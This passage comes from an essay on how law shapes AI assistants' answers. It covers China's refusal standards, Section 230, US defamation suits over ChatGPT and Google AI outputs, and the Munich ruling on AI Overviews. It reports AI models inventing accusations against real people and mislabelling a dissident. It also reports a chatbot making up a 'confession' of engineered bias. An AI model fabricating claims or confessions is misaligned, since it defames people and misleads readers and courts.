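China regulates the answers of every assistant offered to its public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard published in 2024 sets tests for applying these rules. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The standard also limits evasion by requiring another 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political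 system, history and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and the United States in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for the GPT and Llama models. The refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. In January 2025, the testing company Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts chosen for their sensitivity, and it refused about 85%.

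Some of this could come from training on an already censored Chinese internet. But Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models were also more restrictive in English, which suggests that their makers had intervened. One Chinese model also described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, an error that a reader could miss more easily than a refusal.

### Other people's words and the company's own

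Courts also influence assistants by holding companies liable for false statements that damage someone's reputation. In the United States, a newspaper is generally responsible for a defamatory claim it repeats, even if it names the source. Online services have much stronger protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under its key sentence, which Brown quotes in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, nobody may treat such a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta.

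Section 230 counts anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing information as its provider. An assistant writes its own sentences, so it seems to fall outside the law's protection. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, thinks so, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, as GZERO Media reported. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer agree in *Can AI Libel You*.

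The law firm Crowell & Moring argues the opposite, that an assistant is a neutral tool for processing what others wrote, like the software platforms use to recommend other people's posts. Courts have protected platforms that use such software, and have compared recommending posts to an editor deciding where to place a story. The comparison between assistants and recommendation software works best when an answer quotes a source closely and worst when it invents something. Recommending a post doesn't change its words, but an assistant can present an allegation as fact by dropping "allegedly".

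Reason quotes law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that the law might treat the model and the person prompting it as "some kind of co-creators". It would be harsh to hold a company responsible when someone has worked hard to get around its safeguards. But a person who asks an ordinary question about the news hasn't written any part of a false answer.

In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. By July 2026 judges seemed more reluctant to apply the law early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Much of the law's value lies in ending cases before they become expensive, and even platforms that host other people's posts have lost some of that benefit. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User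 Speech*, reports that a federal appeals court decided in August that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's decision to deny it immunity.

AI companies have avoided testing whether Section 230 covers their assistants' answers. OpenAI did not invoke the law in its first American defamation case, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that the company saw no reason to risk losing the protection when it could win on other grounds.

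### American lawsuits

That case began in 2023, when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist realised this was untrue and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, because of ChatGPT's warnings. The court also held that OpenAI had been neither negligent nor malicious, because it had made efforts to reduce such errors.

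The result was fair in this case because the only known reader did not believe the claim. As a general rule, though, it would encourage companies to protect themselves by putting "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under every answer, although such blanket warnings do little for readers.

Quinn Emanuel reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. According to the complaint, none of the cited pages supported this, and customers cancelled contracts, so some readers apparently did believe the answer. Wolf River wants more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

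Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, shown that anyone else saw the statements, or shown "actual malice". Public figures in the United States must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion, and it assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory.

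Malice is a strange test for a model's output, because the court has to look at the state of mind of the people at Google who were responsible for it. Starbuck's best argument is that he wrote to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 statements. The contents of those letters are not yet public, but if they identified the same kind of falsehood, Google can hardly say it had no warning.

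His other evidence is much weaker. He says Google's AI admitted that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him. Chatbots can make up such confessions as easily as anything else. Adams allowed the claims because Delaware's rules at this stage require only that success be possible, not probable. She also postponed deciding what effect Google's disclaimers have. The case can therefore proceed, but the decision does not settle whether Google is liable.

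Lawsuits can affect editorial policy without any ruling. Starbuck had also sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped the case (Claims Journal, 2026) under an August 2025 settlement that made him an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Meta owed him a correction, but the settlement also gave a political campaigner a say in how Meta's assistant answers everyone else.

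### The Munich ruling

A German court went further in a judgment of 28 May 2026, which became widely known on 12 June. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews that appeared in January when someone searched for their online shop's name and the German word for "scam". One began with "Yes", followed by a claim that the company was known for dubious business practices. Google's AI had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, and its first source was a lawyers' article that didn't mention the publishers.

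German law distinguishes between someone who causes a harm directly and someone who only contributes to it. Search engines normally belong to the second group, and have to act only when they learn of an obvious violation. As Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, points out, the falsehood in this case was ordinary but the theory of liability was not. The court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly responsible because the Overviews were Google's own statements. It gave several reasons:

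- Google's AI had evaluated the results and presented them in its own words and its own order.
- It had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google could compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anyone.
- The publishers could not sue the linked sites, which had never made the claims, so without a case against Google they might have had no remedy.

Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and added that the feature would not be very useful if everyone had to check every link. Evidence that people rarely open links supports the court on this point.

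Some of the disputed sentences counted as opinions, which German law protects strongly. But the court gave Google's interest in expressing them less weight because an algorithm had produced them and they did not reflect the convictions of anyone at Google. An assistant's opinion that a business is dishonest may therefore receive less protection than a columnist's.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The court did not need to decide whether Google must act before anyone complains, because the publishers had warned Google on 2 February and a similar Overview still appeared eight days later. It issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had not asked for damages. They also lost on two points, one of which concerned a sentence that neither Overview contained and that readers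 could at most have inferred.

Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). It had one month to do so, and TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that full proceedings must normally follow unless Google accepts the injunction as final.

Other German courts may not follow Munich. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because it thought users understood the results as summaries of other people's pages. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers that reasoning and warns that liability for every answer could make companies too restrictive. But the two cases involved different areas of law, and an answer that adds its own accusation does more than summarize other people's pages. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court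 accepted that a false Overview could be unlawful, but PPC Land reports that the court dismissed the claim because the Overview wasn't false.

### How liability changes the answer

Legal risk increases the company's loss from a false statement, and the earlier illustration can show how an assistant might respond. Suppose liability adds 10 to the loss for each kind of falsehood it covers and leaves the other losses unchanged.

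| Rule | False assertion costs | False attributed claim costs | Withhold below | Assert above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Liability for assertions only | 20 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Liability for attributed claims too | 20 | 13 | 0.81 | 0.875 |

If a company is liable only for its own assertions, it has a reason to make its assistant attribute more claims and behave like a neutral conduit. If it is also liable for claims the assistant attributes to others, the assistant withholds any claim that is less than 81% likely to be true, much as a cautious gatekeeper would. Courts could therefore strongly influence which position companies adopt, even if no judge intends to.

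Liability also covers only some mistakes. A business can sue over a false accusation, but a reader misled into believing that Russia has taken a village usually can't, and neither can one whose assistant left out a true report. The law therefore discourages false accusations but not omissions. This supports strict rules on accusations against named people and businesses, but not extending those rules to every error in the news.

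### What could make this power legitimate

Most editorial choices, such as which account of an event to present first, don't harm anyone enough to justify a lawsuit, yet a few companies make them for hundreds of millions of people. This power is legitimate if people who dislike a choice still have good reason to accept the company's right to make it.

Companies can point out that nobody has to use their assistant. Someone who dislikes Grok can switch to Claude within a minute, which is easier than changing a country's public broadcaster. But people can only reject editorial choices they notice. Pacific Sun's *A Summary Judgement of Chatbots, Search Engine Overviews and Other BS* cites a June 2026 Pew report in which about 60% of Americans said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. The column also mentions an MIT study in which chatbots gave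 less accurate answers to people with weaker English or less formal education, who may find the errors harder to spot.

When a company publishes its rules, people can complain if it breaks them. Publication also makes secret favours riskier, because an employee or a researcher may expose the difference between the rules and the product. But the company writes the rules, interprets them and can replace them. Grok's searches for Musk's posts also show that a model can behave in ways the rules don't cover. OpenAI's promise not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity is good, but users can't verify it.

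Outside auditors can check whether a product behaves as its company promised, as the *Times* did with Grok. But an auditor who measures slant has to decide what a neutral answer would be, and the auditor has no public mandate to decide that either. This objection is weaker against tests that don't require defining a neutral answer, such as swapping the names of outlets or protesters. Several auditors with different politics could run the same test. They would need access to the consumer product, because a model without its usual prompts can behave quite differently, as Grok did.

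An independent editorial board could hear complaints and approve changes to the rules, but it would depend on the owner it is supposed to restrain. When Murdoch bought *The Times* of London in 1981, he promised to protect its editor's independence, with independent directors to enforce the promise. The editor, Harold Evans, was forced out within about a year. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of its members. Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer, but its advice on policy doesn't bind Meta.

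A board for an assistant would need a fixed budget, members whom the owner can't dismiss, and one specific power, such as a veto over new political instructions in the system prompt. The company should still be free to withdraw an instruction immediately after something like Grok's antisemitic posts. Such a board might have stopped the July instruction about the media, but only if xAI had shown it the complete prompt. It would be far too slow to review individual answers.

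Users could instead make some of the choices themselves through settings. One reader might want unconfirmed reports about a port explosion, clearly marked, while another would rather wait for the investigators. Such settings accommodate people who weigh errors differently. They become harmful when they change the facts. A setting that let users choose who won the 2020 election would only give them the answer they already preferred. Settings also shouldn't give users control over accusations against other people, who never agreed to the risk. And since most people never open a settings menu, the company's default would remain the editorial policy for nearly everyone.
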